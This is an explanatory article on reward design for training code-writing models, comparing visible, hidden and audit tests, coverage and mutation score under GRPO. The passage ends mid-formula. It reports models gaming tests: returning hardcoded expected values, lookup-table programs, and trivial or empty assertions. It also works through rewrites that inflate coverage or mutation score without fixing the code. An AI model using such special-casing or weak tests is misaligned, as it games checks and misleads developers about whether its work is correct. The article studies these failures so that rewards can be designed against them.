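# Coverage, mutation score and hidden tests as rewards for code-writing models, and the gaming they invite

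## How a code-training reward is built, and what special-casing is

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes outputs with high rewards more likely. When the output is a computer program, the scoring procedure is usually a test suite, a set of tests that each run the program on one input and compare the result with the expected answer. A test suite needs neither a human judge nor a learned reward model, which is a second model that scores outputs in the judge's place. DeepSeek-AI, the company behind the R1 reasoning model, used such rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. It explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had found learned reward models susceptible to reward hacking, in which outputs earn high rewards without doing what the designers wanted.

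A test suite checks a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass by recognising those inputs and returning prepared answers. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes a commercial model that occasionally did this. The model usually tried general solutions first, but after repeated failures it sometimes returned the expected test values directly, often with a code comment marking the special case. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning and partly mitigated it before launch. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a coding agent's "C compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table.

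One proposed remedy is to base the reward on more than the pass rate. Designers can include how much of the program the tests execute, how many small deliberate faults the tests catch, or the results of tests that the model cannot read. Whether any of these helps depends on how the reward works, starting with how training uses it to change the model.

### From a score to an update

In each round of training, the model writes several programs for each task in a batch. A test runner executes them, each program receives a reward, and the update raises the probability of the programs with higher rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a teaching version of the scoring step in about two dozen lines of Python. The function copies the program and the tests into a temporary directory and runs the tests with a three-second limit. It returns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise,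 including on a timeout, and nobody reads the program.

For the update, the "workhorse", in the phrase of *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The older method that it simplifies trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group as the yardstick instead. If the model writes *G* programs for a task and they earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of program *i* is

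$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A program with a positive advantage becomes more likely, a program with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage pushes harder. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question; DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 for R1. Take a group of 16 in which four programs pass and twelve fail, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. A clip on the change in each token's probability keeps any single update small. An optional penalty holds the model near a reference copy of itself, though many implementations drop it.

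In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an output receives the same advantage. When a program with fifty sound lines and one special case passes its tests, the update reinforces the special case along with the rest. The advantage also depends only on how a program's reward compares with the others in its group. If all programs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes no reward signal. *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this as a limitation that is most severe on tasks that are too easy or too difficult for the model.

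### Writers and tests

The model in training can be a solution writer, which produces the program that solves the task, or a test writer, which produces a test suite. One model can also do both. *MIST-RL* (2026) trains a test writer, combining reinforcement learning with the deliberate faults mentioned above.

Tests differ in whether the solution writer can read them and in how their results are used. The solution writer can read the visible tests while it works. It cannot read the hidden tests, but their results count towards its reward. Audit tests are not shown to the model and do not affect its reward; developers run them only to measure how good the programs are. Many papers call these held-out tests, and the held-out suite of Zhao and colleagues is an audit suite because it is used only for evaluation. Hidden and audit tests are easy to confuse because both are secret, but training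 pushes the model towards whatever passes the hidden tests and does not push it to pass the audit tests.

R1's training data contained two kinds of coding task. The 17,000 competition problems typically showed the model several input-output examples, while a larger hidden suite tested its program. The 8,000 bug-fixing tasks showed the model the unit tests along with the faulty code.

The tests also need inputs, and the procedure that chooses them, whether random or designed, is called the input generator. For one collection of competition problems whose original tests were not public, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model write input generators. DeepSeek-AI then used known-correct submissions to remove invalid test cases, and kept the subsets that exposed faults in known-incorrect submissions. Those incorrect submissions were presumably honest attempts, so a filter like this favors tests that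 catch ordinary mistakes.

### Guards, fallbacks and three programs

An invented example, which comes from none of the works cited, makes the vocabulary concrete. The task is to return the *n*th prime, p(*n*), for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The visible tests are p(1) = 2, p(2) = 3 and p(5) = 11. The guarded program handles exactly those inputs:

```python
def p(n):
    if n == 1:
        return 2
    if n == 2:
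        return 3
    if n == 5:
        return 11
    return 0
```

The table program keeps the same three answers in a dictionary:

```python
def p(n):
    return {1: 2, 2: 3, 5: 11}[n]
```

The general program counts upwards and tries every possible divisor:

```python
def p(n):
    c = 1
    while n > 0:
        c += 1
        if all(c % d != 0 for d in range(2, c)):
            n -= 1
    return c
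```

All three pass the visible tests. For *n* = 3, where the right answer is 5, the guarded program returns 0, the table program stops with an error, and the general program returns 5.

Special-casing means writing code that recognises particular inputs and returns answers prepared for them. The condition that selects a special case is its guard, and the code that handles every other input is the fallback. The guarded program has three guards and a fallback, `return 0`, which is wrong for every input that reaches it. In the table program, the dictionary's keys serve as guards and there is no fallback. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a paper on what reward hacking does to a model's wider behaviour, uses a narrower notion, hardcoding test cases, in which the program checks whether an input comes from the tests and, if so, returns the expected output without following the intended logic.

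A special case can be acceptable. A function that returns the *n*th prime may return 2 immediately for *n* = 1 and then search only the odd numbers, and a library may store the first thousand primes and compute the rest. These fast paths are legitimate because both the stored answers and the fallback are correct, so the fallback is the part to inspect.

Suppose a programmer writes the general loop but counts 1 as a prime by mistake. The loop returns 1, 2 and 7 on the visible tests and fails all three. If the programmer puts the guarded program's three guards in front of the loop, the code passes all three tests, but its answer for every other *n* is still wrong. This version would be much harder for a reviewer to catch than the table program, because most of its lines are a real attempt to compute the answer. It also fits the sequence Anthropic described, in which general attempts come first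 and special cases for the tests that still fail come afterwards.

When the reward is only the visible pass rate, the guarded, table and general programs each get a reward of 1. If the group of 16 from above contains two copies of the guarded program, one table program, one general program and twelve failures, all four passing programs get the same push of +1.73, so three quarters of the upward push goes to special-casing. If every program in the group passes, none gets a push in either direction, and special-casing stays as common as it was.

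### Coverage, mutants and the composite reward

Additional measures, such as coverage, are meant to break such ties. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that a test suite executes, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur. *Branch coverage measurement*, a manual page for the Python tool Coverage.py, defines the percentage as actual executions divided by execution opportunities. Each line counts as one opportunity, and branch mode also counts each destination of a branch. Batchelder, the tool's author, illustrates the difference between line and branch coverage with a four-line function containing one `if`. A single call in which the condition is true runs every line but never takes the jump that skips the body of the `if`.

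A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, made according to a rule called a mutation operator. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the example of replacing `==` with `!=`. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant that no test kills survives. If the operator changes `n == 5` to `n != 5` in the guarded program, the mutant returns 0 for *n* = 5, and the visible test p(5) = 11 kills it.

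The mutation score is the share of mutants that a suite kills, but papers differ on which mutants to include in the total. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the proportion of killed mutants. The study of equivalent mutants just cited and *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) both exclude equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, in the general program, `while n != 0` does the same as `while n > 0` for every positive whole number. The 2025 benchmark also counts a kill only if the suite passes on the original program, which rules out a suite that fails on everything.

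The composite reward adds these measures up:

$$R = w_V V + w_C C + w_M M + w_H H$$

Here *V* is the share of visible tests that the program passes, *C* the coverage, *M* the mutation score and *H* the share of hidden tests passed. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the designers choose the weights *w*. With every weight except *w_V* at zero, the formula reduces to the visible pass rate. A program that passes two tests out of three then gets partial credit, whereas the textbook function above gives it no reward.

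DeepSeek-AI added a reward for correct formatting to R1's accuracy reward, with equal weight. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025, found that fixed weighted sums like this are common, but that papers rarely report putting the components on a comparable scale first. Of the five types of reward signal it identifies, execution, which covers compilation and test results, is dominant. The others are similarity to a reference text, retrieval quality, coverage, and preference, which is the judgement of people or of a learned model.

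Masud and colleagues group line, branch and mutation measures under the heading of coverage. In their survey, these measures appear mainly in fuzzing, the automated search for inputs that make a program fail. Reaching new code is a large part of the goal in fuzzing, and one system in the survey gives a higher reward for inputs that reach rarely covered regions. The survey contains little about using coverage to reward models that write solutions rather than test inputs. Its literature search ended in December 2025, too early to include work such as *MIST-RL*.

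Masud and colleagues advise against weighted sums in which a high proxy score can offset failed tests. For example, if *V* and *C* each have a weight of 0.5, a program that passes two of three visible tests at full coverage earns 0.83, while one that passes all three at 60 per cent coverage earns 0.80. They suggest treating correctness as a constraint instead, so that no other term can make up for a failed check.

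GRPO further complicates the choice of weights because its advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation. When everything else in the group is equal, the size of a weight stops mattering. If four programs all pass the visible tests and one also earns a bonus of 0.01 for some added measure, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.01, the standard deviation is about 0.0043, and the fourth program's advantage is +1.73. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantage. Once a model passes the visible tests reliably, a term that was meant to have a small effect can therefore determine the entire update for a task.

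### Who writes each half of the pair

Coverage and mutation score each depend on both the test suite and the program. For example, the three visible tests execute every line of the table program and the general program but miss the last line of the guarded program. A test writer can therefore raise coverage by adding tests, and a solution writer can raise it by changing the program, for instance by deleting a line that no test reaches. The same is true of mutation score, because mutants are altered copies of the program and a different program yields different mutants.

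The visible pass rate also depends on both a suite and a program, but the task's authors have written down the right answers, so the solution writer can't change the fact that the fifth prime is 11. Coverage and mutation score don't by themselves check the program against independently written answers. If the program is just `return 0` and the suite's only test expects p(3) to be 0, the suite has full coverage and kills the mutant `return 1`.

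It matters, then, who writes what, and which program supplies the mutants:

| Arrangement | Who writes the program | Who writes the suite | Which program is mutated | What the model can change to raise the mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution writer, given suite | The model | The task's authors | The model's program | The program |
| Test writer, given program | The task's authors | The model | The authors' program | The suite |
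| One model in both parts | The model | The model | The model's program | The program and the suite |
| One model in both parts, with a reference solution | The model | The model | The authors' reference solution | The suite |
| Solution writer, given suite and reference solution | The model | The task's authors | The authors' reference solution | Nothing |

Coverage follows the same pattern, except that it depends on which program the tool measures rather than which program is mutated. In the last arrangement the score is constant, so adding it to the solution writer's reward raises every program's reward and the group mean by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. Measuring a suite against a reference solution can still help the task's authors improve the suite before training starts.

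A reference solution is more useful when the model writes the tests. The model then doesn't control the program its tests run against and, provided the reference is correct, the score again depends on the task. But somebody must supply a correct solution for every training task. Without one, a system can still learn from the model's own programs and tests together. CURE, one of the systems in the survey by Masud and colleagues, trains a test generator alongside the coder, using the results of running generated programs against generated tests.

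The hidden pass rate, *H*, needs no mutants. The model writes only the program, and somebody else writes the test suite, which the model cannot read. To raise *H*, the model has to write a program that gives the expected answers on the suite's inputs.

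## Coverage in the reward

Coverage's one clear strength against special-casing is that it falls when a program contains code that no test reaches. In the guarded program, that code is the fallback. The only visible input that reaches `n == 5` is 5 itself, so the visible tests execute six of the program's seven statements (86 per cent) and take five of its six branch outcomes (83 per cent).

The signal is stronger when the three guards come before the loop that wrongly counts 1 as a prime. That version has twelve statements and passes every visible test, but those tests run only the six statements that make up the guards, so coverage is 50 per cent.

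In the figures below for these programs and some variants, the `def` line is not counted, and each `if` or `while` is a decision with two outcomes. The correct value of p(3) is 5.

| Program | Statements run | Branch outcomes taken | p(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 6 of 7 (86%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 |
| Guards in front of a faulty loop | 6 of 12 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 |
| Table | 1 of 1 (100%) | No branches | Error |
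| Guarded, with 13 useless statements | 19 of 20 (95%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 |
| Guarded, with the last answer as fallback | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 11 |
| General | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 |
| General, with an error for *n* < 1 | 7 of 8 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 |

### Raising the ratio without fixing the program

The table program gets full coverage because its only statement runs on every call. Suppose a GRPO group contains two guarded programs, one table program and one general program. All four pass the visible tests, so only coverage separates them. The guarded programs each get an advantage of −1, and the table and general programs each get +1, whatever the weight on coverage. The update therefore discourages special-casing with guards but reinforces special-casing with a table as strongly as the correct solution. The table form is also plausible, since Zhao and colleagues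 found a lookup table in place of a C compiler.

A solution writer can also keep the guards and dilute the fallback. Coverage is a ratio, so a statement that always runs adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. With *k* such statements at the top of the guarded program, line coverage is

$$C = \frac{6 + k}{7 + k}$$

and thirteen assignments to a variable that nothing uses bring it to 19 of 20, or 95 per cent. The fallback is as wrong as before, and there is still exactly one statement that no test reaches. A penalty on the number of unreached statements, rather than their share, would not change with padding.

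Branch coverage is harder to inflate with this kind of padding because assignments add no branch outcomes, so the padded program stays at five of six. To reach 95 per cent, the model would have to add seven useless decisions, each of which comes out both true and false somewhere in the three tests. This takes more code and looks odder than adding assignments.

A shorter rewrite defeats both measures. The guarded program can drop its last guard and use that guard's prepared answer as the fallback:

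```python
def p(n):
    if n == 1:
        return 2
    if n == 2:
        return 3
    return 11
```

The three visible tests now run every statement and take every branch outcome. The program is two statements shorter than the original and returns 11 for every input above 2.

Coverage also doesn't measure missing functionality, because its denominator contains only code that exists. Of the special-casing programs in the table, only the one with the faulty loop contains any code to look for primes, and the others lose no coverage for omitting it. Adding functionality can even lower the score. Suppose the task also asks for an error when *n* is below 1, and no visible test uses such an input. The general program wrongly returns 1 for *n* = 0 but has full coverage. If the solution writer adds the missing check, the program gains two statements, only one of which the tests run. Coverage drops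 to 88 per cent for lines and 83 per cent for branches, the same branch figure as the guarded program's. Training on this reward therefore encourages a model to leave out error handling unless the visible tests happen to trigger it.

These calculations show only which rewrites would increase the reward. A model being trained to write solutions may not find them, and most of the experience with coverage rewards comes from models trained to write tests.

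### Paying a test writer for coverage

When the task supplies the program, a test writer cannot pad it, shorten it or turn it into a table. The writer can raise coverage only by finding inputs that reach more of the code, which is useful, but coding agents often fail to do this. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from five coding agents. Where an agent changed both code and tests, its tests raised the coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9 per cent of the Java cases and 22.5 per cent of the Python cases. Existing tests already covered 61.5 per cent of the changed lines in Java, which left less to gain, but only 27.0 per cent in Python.

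The trouble is that coverage records which code ran and not whether the test examined the result. The part of a test that decides whether it passes, usually an assertion, is its oracle. Take the general program and this one-line test:

```python
assert p(5) is not None
```

The call runs all six statements and takes all four branch outcomes, so coverage is 100 per cent. The assertion would also pass on the guarded program, the table program and a program that returns 0 for everything.

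CVeDRL, a test writer with 0.6 billion parameters, shows what happens when coverage is a large part of the reward. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained it with GRPO to write unit tests for solutions known to be correct. Its tests then serve to choose among several candidate programs for a new problem: the candidate that passes the most tests wins. In the basic version, a test with valid syntax earns one point for that, plus

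$$r = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the test crashes} \\ -1.5 & \text{if it runs but expects a wrong output} \\ c & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

where *c* is the branch coverage, between 0 and 1.

Shi and colleagues found that this reward led the model to test ordinary inputs and overlook many boundary conditions. They attribute this to a diminishing reward at high coverage. The formula actually adds the same reward for every percentage point, but trying for the last few is risky. Suppose a test passes at 90 per cent coverage, and one more assertion on a boundary case would bring it to 100. If the model predicts the output correctly, the reward rises from 0.9 to 1. If it gets the output wrong and the whole test fails, the reward drops to −1.5. The extra assertion is worth adding only if the model is more than 96 per cent sure of the answer.

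Their remedy replaces *c* with an exponential curve:

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}} = \frac{e^{\alpha c} - 1}{e^{\alpha} - 1}$$

The curve still runs from 0 to 1, but a larger α makes it flatter at low coverage and steeper near the top. With α = 3, half coverage earns 0.18 and 90 per cent earns 0.73. In the case above, the model would now need to be only about 89 per cent sure. The final version also estimates each program's difficulty from measures of its complexity and maintainability. It uses the estimate to raise the reward for passing on hard programs and reduce the penalty for failing on them.

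Shi and colleagues trained versions with and without the exponential curve and tested them on two standard sets of Python problems:

| Rest of the reward | Benchmark | Branch coverage, without → with the curve | Assertions, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | MBPP+ | 89.8% → 96.8% | 3.75 → 3.08 |
| Syntax | HumanEval+ | 94.8% → 97.4% | 3.64 → 2.75 |
| Syntax and difficulty | MBPP+ | 92.1% → 97.4% | 3.47 → 3.13 |
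| Syntax and difficulty | HumanEval+ | 94.6% → 97.5% | 3.88 → 2.41 |

In all four comparisons, the curve raised coverage and the number of assertions fell. Shi and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency. They reason that each extra assertion is another chance to fail, so the model writes the fewest that achieve the coverage. A few exact assertions can be more useful than many vague ones, so the count alone does not show that the tests got worse. But the reward does not encourage any checks beyond those needed to reach the code.

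`assert p(5) is not None` would earn the maximum under either version, but the model evidently did not settle on tests like that. On MBPP+, 15.8 per cent of the final model's tests still failed because they expected a wrong output, which would hardly ever happen with a test that only rules out `None`. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the candidate programs for MBPP+, using CVeDRL's tests to choose among them raised accuracy from 71.3 to 76.9 per cent, and tests that every candidate passes could not have done that. Perhaps the model kept comparing outputs with exact values as it had before, or perhaps training never sampled enough trivial tests to reinforce them. Shi and colleagues still list among the limitations that the tests do not distinguish correct solutions well, and they suggest adding mutation.

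They also give a theoretical argument for rewarding coverage. For *N* candidate programs and *M* test suites, they derive a lower bound on the reliability *p* that assertions need:

$$p \ge \frac{1 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{M}\ln\left(\frac{1-q}{1-q'}N\right)}}{1 + c}$$

Here *q* is the chance that a given candidate is correct and *q′* the overall chance of picking a correct program. As *M* grows, the square root shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches 1/(1 + *c*). Assertions must then be right 67 per cent of the time at half coverage but only 50 per cent at full coverage, so higher coverage can make up for less reliable assertions. The weakness lies in turning this bound into a reward, because during training an assertion counts as right if it holds for the correct program. An assertion that the output is not `None` always meets this condition, so accuracy appears to be well above the bound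 even though the test cannot separate a good candidate from a bad one.

The company CGFT reported on its blog that when it rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for writing tests that passed and raised coverage, the model produced trivial assertions. This is one company's anecdotal account of its own training run, but the result is what one would expect from that reward.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, left coverage out of the reward for their test writer and relied mainly on mutation score, the usual replacement. They regard coverage as highly correlated with mutation score but weaker, and they expect a coverage reward to invite assertions like `is not None`. Their experiments vary other parts of the reward but never add coverage, so they did not measure its effect. Their model still reached higher coverage than the baselines, which suggests that a separate coverage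 term may be unnecessary.

### How often models write tests that check little

Concern about tests without real checks predates these systems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2023), Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex model write C# tests for methods from 82 open-source projects. About 31 per cent of the tests contained no assertion, and 37 per cent never called the method they were meant to test. The researchers then rewarded the model for properties that a parser can detect without running the tests. For a single property, the reward was −1 for invalid syntax, 0 for a valid test without the property and 1 for a valid test with it.

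Training improved the tests on those measures. One model's share of tests with an assertion rose from 73 to 95 per cent on projects it had not trained on, and its share that called the target method rose from 73 to 92 per cent. But training was unstable, and some runs collapsed into a narrow range of outputs such as empty tests. An empty test contains no duplicate assertions and no conditional logic, so it earns the full reward for avoiding either. Steenhoek and colleagues handled this by first fine-tuning the model on good examples, and then choosing from each run the version that did best across all the properties on separate validation data.

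They left coverage to future work. A natural combination would use the parser to check for an assertion and the coverage tool to check that the code runs. The `is not None` test would still get full marks, because it contains an assertion, calls the function and executes every line.

Several studies from 2026 count weak tests in code that agents have submitted to real projects. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) reports the highest figure, based on 86,156 changes to test files by five agents. In 80.2 per cent of them, the added lines contained no assertion or only a weak check, such as a check that a value exists or that a mock object, a stand-in for a real component, received a call. This figure covers only the changes, not the complete files, and an agent that edits two lines of a well-written test file may add no assertion and still leave a strong test behind. New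 files avoid this problem, and the share of them with strong checks ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 67 per cent for Claude Code. The agents' activity dates from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer models may do better.

In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) report much better results. They rated 85.4 per cent of agents' assertions in Python test files as strong, against 88.1 per cent of human developers'. Much of the difference from the 80.2 per cent figure probably comes from what each study counts. Jhanglani and colleagues classify assertions, so their percentage leaves out test functions that have none, while Banik and colleagues count those functions as weak.

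Agents also tried about twice as many kinds of edge case per file as humans did (0.62 against 0.32), although the analysis detects only literal values such as 0, −1, `None` and an empty list. If this result holds up, models don't generally prefer ordinary inputs, and the preference in CVeDRL's first version more likely came from the small model or its linear reward.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares agent-supported and human-authored work in 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. The comparison is within each project and allows for the size of the change. Agent-supported tests more often had an oracle, with odds 1.71 times as high. The study found no difference in how well the two groups covered the production code they changed. In pull requests that changed only tests, agent-supported tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of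 the classes they exercised, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

Developers have usually reviewed merged pull requests, so this sample leaves out the tests that reviewers rejected. The studies of deployed agents also don't report what rewards the agents were trained on, and none of them can show that a coverage reward causes weak assertions. They do provide strong evidence that models can write proper checks, but a coverage reward is the same whether or not the model writes them.

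### Coverage and the ability to catch faults

Older evidence suggests that suites with high coverage don't reliably catch more faults, which makes it more important that coverage ignores assertions. Banik and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found only a weak correlation between coverage and fault detection, and a 2023 study by Hossain and colleagues, which found gaps of up to 51 percentage points between the share of code that mature test suites execute and the share they check. These findings seem hard to reconcile with the high correlation between coverage and mutation score that Huang and colleagues assume. Suite size may explain part of the difference, since larger suites tend both to run more code and to catch more faults. A correlation among ordinary test suites is also a poor guide to what happens when coverage is rewarded, because developers who reach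 a new branch usually check what it does, while a model can earn its reward without checking.

In *GEM*, Celik and Mahmoud measured the branch coverage and mutation score of tests written by four recent models. On a sample of 100 Python functions, OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-max reached 84.3 per cent coverage and a mutation score of 72.7 per cent. The other three models also had higher coverage than mutation scores. On a set of C++ problems the order reversed, and the same OpenAI model reached 78.0 per cent coverage and a mutation score of 86.2 per cent. Coverage is a percentage of branches and mutation score is a percentage of mutants, so a gap between them means little by itself.

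Comparing two models on the same measure is more useful. On the Python sample, Llama 4 Maverick reached 87.4 per cent branch coverage and Qwen3-Coder 86.3 per cent, but Qwen3-Coder's mutation score was more than seven points higher. Even this comparison is rough, because each model produced working test suites for fewer than a third of the functions, and not necessarily the same ones.

The clearest evidence comes from Celik and Mahmoud, who showed each model up to ten of the mutants that had survived its tests and asked for stronger assertions. One round of this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's mutation score from 81.1 to 86.1 per cent on the same sample, while its branch coverage rose only from 91.0 to 91.8 per cent. A reward based on branch coverage would therefore have barely increased.

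## Mutation score in the reward

Mutation score can rise without any new coverage because running a changed line is not enough to kill a mutant. Suppose a mutation tool changes the remainder `c % d` in the general program to integer division, `c // d`. The mutant accepts every number as prime, because `c // d` is at least 1 whenever `d` is smaller than `c`. The test p(1) = 2 runs the changed line but never performs the division, because 2 has no divisors to try. The test p(2) = 3 performs the division once, but 3 % 2 and 3 // 2 are both 1. Only the test p(5) = 11 kills the mutant, because the mutant returns 6.

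The test `assert p(5) is not None` takes the same path, but 6 is not `None` either, so the mutant survives. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports real cases of this, including suites with 100 per cent coverage and a mutation score of 4 per cent.

A test that checks no values can still kill a mutant by making it crash or run out of time, which most tools count as a kill. If a mutant changes the key 5 in the table program's dictionary to 6, the bare call `p(5)` stops with an error. Bare calls on the three visible inputs would kill half of that program's six constant mutants.

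Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a coding agent to repair issues in real software projects and to write a test for each repair. A test got credit for killing a mutant only when an assertion failed, not when the code raised an uncaught error. On 270 issues kept out of training, the agent resolved 43.0 per cent at the first attempt. When uncaught errors also counted as kills, it resolved 39.6 per cent, the same as with no reward for its tests.

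### When the tool mutates the model's own program

When the mutants are made from the solution writer's own program, the mutation score depends on that program as well as on the test suite, and programs that special-case particular inputs score well.

The table program contains six numbers. Adding 1 to any of them breaks the visible test that uses it, so all six mutants die and the score is 100 per cent. Now give the program a default answer:

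```python
def p(n):
    return {1: 2, 2: 3, 5: 11}.get(n, 0)
```

No visible test reaches the 0, so the mutant that changes it to 1 survives. The score drops to 6 of 7, or 86 per cent. A solution writer can therefore raise its score by deleting the fallback, without making the program more correct.

The general program offers more places to make a change. These are ten plausible mutants:

| Change | Outcome on the visible tests |
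|---|---|
| `c = 1` to `c = 2` | Killed, p(1) returns 3 |
| `n > 0` to `n >= 0` | Killed, p(1) returns 3 |
| `n > 0` to `n != 0` | Survives |
| `n > 0` to `n > 1` | Killed, p(1) returns 1 |
| `c += 1` to `c += 2` | Killed, p(1) returns 3 |
| `c % d` to `c // d` | Killed, p(5) returns 6 |
| `range(2, c)` to `range(3, c)` | Killed, p(5) returns 7 |
| `range(2, c)` to `range(2, c - 1)` | Survives |
| `n -= 1` to `n -= 2` | Killed, p(2) returns 2 |
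| `return c` to `return c + 1` | Killed, p(1) returns 3 |

Both survivors are equivalent mutants. The first is the `n != 0` case described earlier. The second leaves out *c* − 1 as a divisor, which is harmless because no number above 2 is divisible by the number just below it. The correct program therefore scores 80 per cent, and no more tests on valid inputs could raise that.

For the programs with guards, the next table counts one mutant for each number and one for each `==` changed to `!=`. The faulty loop gets the same ten changes as the general program.

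| Program | Mutants killed |
|---|---|
| Guarded | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Guards in front of a faulty loop | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| Guarded, with the last answer as fallback | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Table | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Table, with 0 as default | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| General | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| General, without the equivalent mutants | 8 of 8 (100%) |

As with coverage, the guards in front of a faulty loop rank last. The rest of the ranking is worse than coverage's, which left the table and general programs tied. In the earlier group of two guarded programs, one table program and one general program, if only the mutation score separates them, the table program gets an advantage of +1.41, the guarded programs get 0 and the general program gets −1.41. The update therefore makes memorisation more likely and the correct solution less likely.

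The choice of mutation operators affects the result. The tests kill all five of the general program's mutants that change a number, so a tool that altered only constants would give that program a perfect score too. The equivalent mutants come from operators that change comparisons and arithmetic, which a lookup table doesn't contain.

Removing the equivalent mutants only restores the tie, and no procedure can identify all of them. Mohsin and colleagues mutate the agent's own patch and discard every mutant that passes the task's hidden tests. In the example, this would remove both survivors. They also test the suite against failed repairs from the same GRPO group, which may differ from the agent's patch by more than a small edit.

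Their reward gives passing the hidden tests a weight of 3.0, and the other terms combined can differ by at most 2.6 between patches. A patch that passes the hidden tests therefore always gets a higher reward than one that fails them. The table program would get a lower reward than the general one if the hidden tests included an input such as 3. With this safeguard, the verification reward seems to have improved the repairs as well as the tests, since 43.0 per cent against 39.6 is about nine more issues out of 270.

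### Paying only for new kills

Equivalent mutants matter much less when the task supplies the program, because they lower every test suite's score in the same proportion and so don't change which suite ranks higher. *MIST-RL* and Ockhamareto, the system of Huang and colleagues, both train models to write tests for supplied programs.

In *MIST-RL*, the model writes one test at a time, and a test earns a positive reward only for mutants that the earlier tests left alive. The reward for test *t* is

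$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{fail}} & \text{if it fails on the reference solution} \\ -0.5\,e^{t/10} & \text{if it passes but kills no new mutant} \\ 0.05\,Q_t + \beta\,\Delta_t & \text{if it passes and kills new mutants} \end{cases}$$

Here *R*_fail is a penalty, Δ is the weighted number of new kills, and *Q* is a quality score that favours exact comparisons and is capped to discourage piling up assertions. The paper gives β as 3.0 in one place and 1.0 in another. The penalty for a redundant test grows from 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth. The suite's reward is the sum of these amounts divided by the square root of the number of tests.

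Order matters under this rule, as the three visible tests show when run on the general program's mutants:

| Test | Mutants it kills | Mutants it kills first | Credit if tests share each kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1) = 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| p(2) = 3 | 6 | 1 | 2.17 |
| p(5) = 11 | 8 | 2 | 4.17 |

If each new kill earns one point and the quality score is ignored, the three tests in this order earn 8/√3, or about 4.6. If p(5) = 11 comes first, it kills all eight mutants and the other two tests incur penalties, so the suite earns 3.9. A suite with only p(5) = 11 earns 8.

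The training started from CodeRM-8B, a model already specialised in writing tests. On HumanEval+, the mutation score rose from 45.5 to 74.0 per cent while the average suite shrank from 7.6 to 6.1 tests. Without the incremental rule the score was 65.1 per cent, and without the redundancy penalty the average suite grew to 14.2 tests. In one example, a function decides whether rotating a list can sort it, and the mutant skips rotations by one place. CodeRM-8B's longer tests all missed this mutant, but the trained model killed it with the list [2, 1], which needs exactly that rotation.

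The practical benefit was smaller. When the tests were used to choose among ten candidate programs per problem, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 48.8 per cent, a gain of five problems out of 164. With twenty candidates, the gain was two problems.

To save time, the implementation scores test suites only on mutants that fail a simple preliminary check, which may limit the reward. If this filter works as described, it removes equivalent mutants but also any mutant too subtle for the check, and those subtle mutants are the ones a better test writer should learn to kill.

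### Ockhamareto's suite reward

Ockhamareto's model writes the whole suite in one go. The basic reward is

$$q = 0.2 \times \text{correctness} + 0.8 \times \text{mutation score}$$

where correctness is the share of tests that pass on the reference solution. A suite that doesn't run gets 0. Huang and colleagues left coverage out, for the reasons given earlier.

Two additions distribute the reward more finely. A conciseness bonus of 0.15 to 0.30 goes to every suite in the group of eight that no other suite dominates, meaning that no other suite is at least as good and at least as short while being better on one of the two. The other addition, segment credit, raises or lowers the advantage of the tokens in each test according to how many mutants the test was the first to kill:

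$$o_k = 0.5\left(\frac{f_k}{N} - \bar{f}\right)$$

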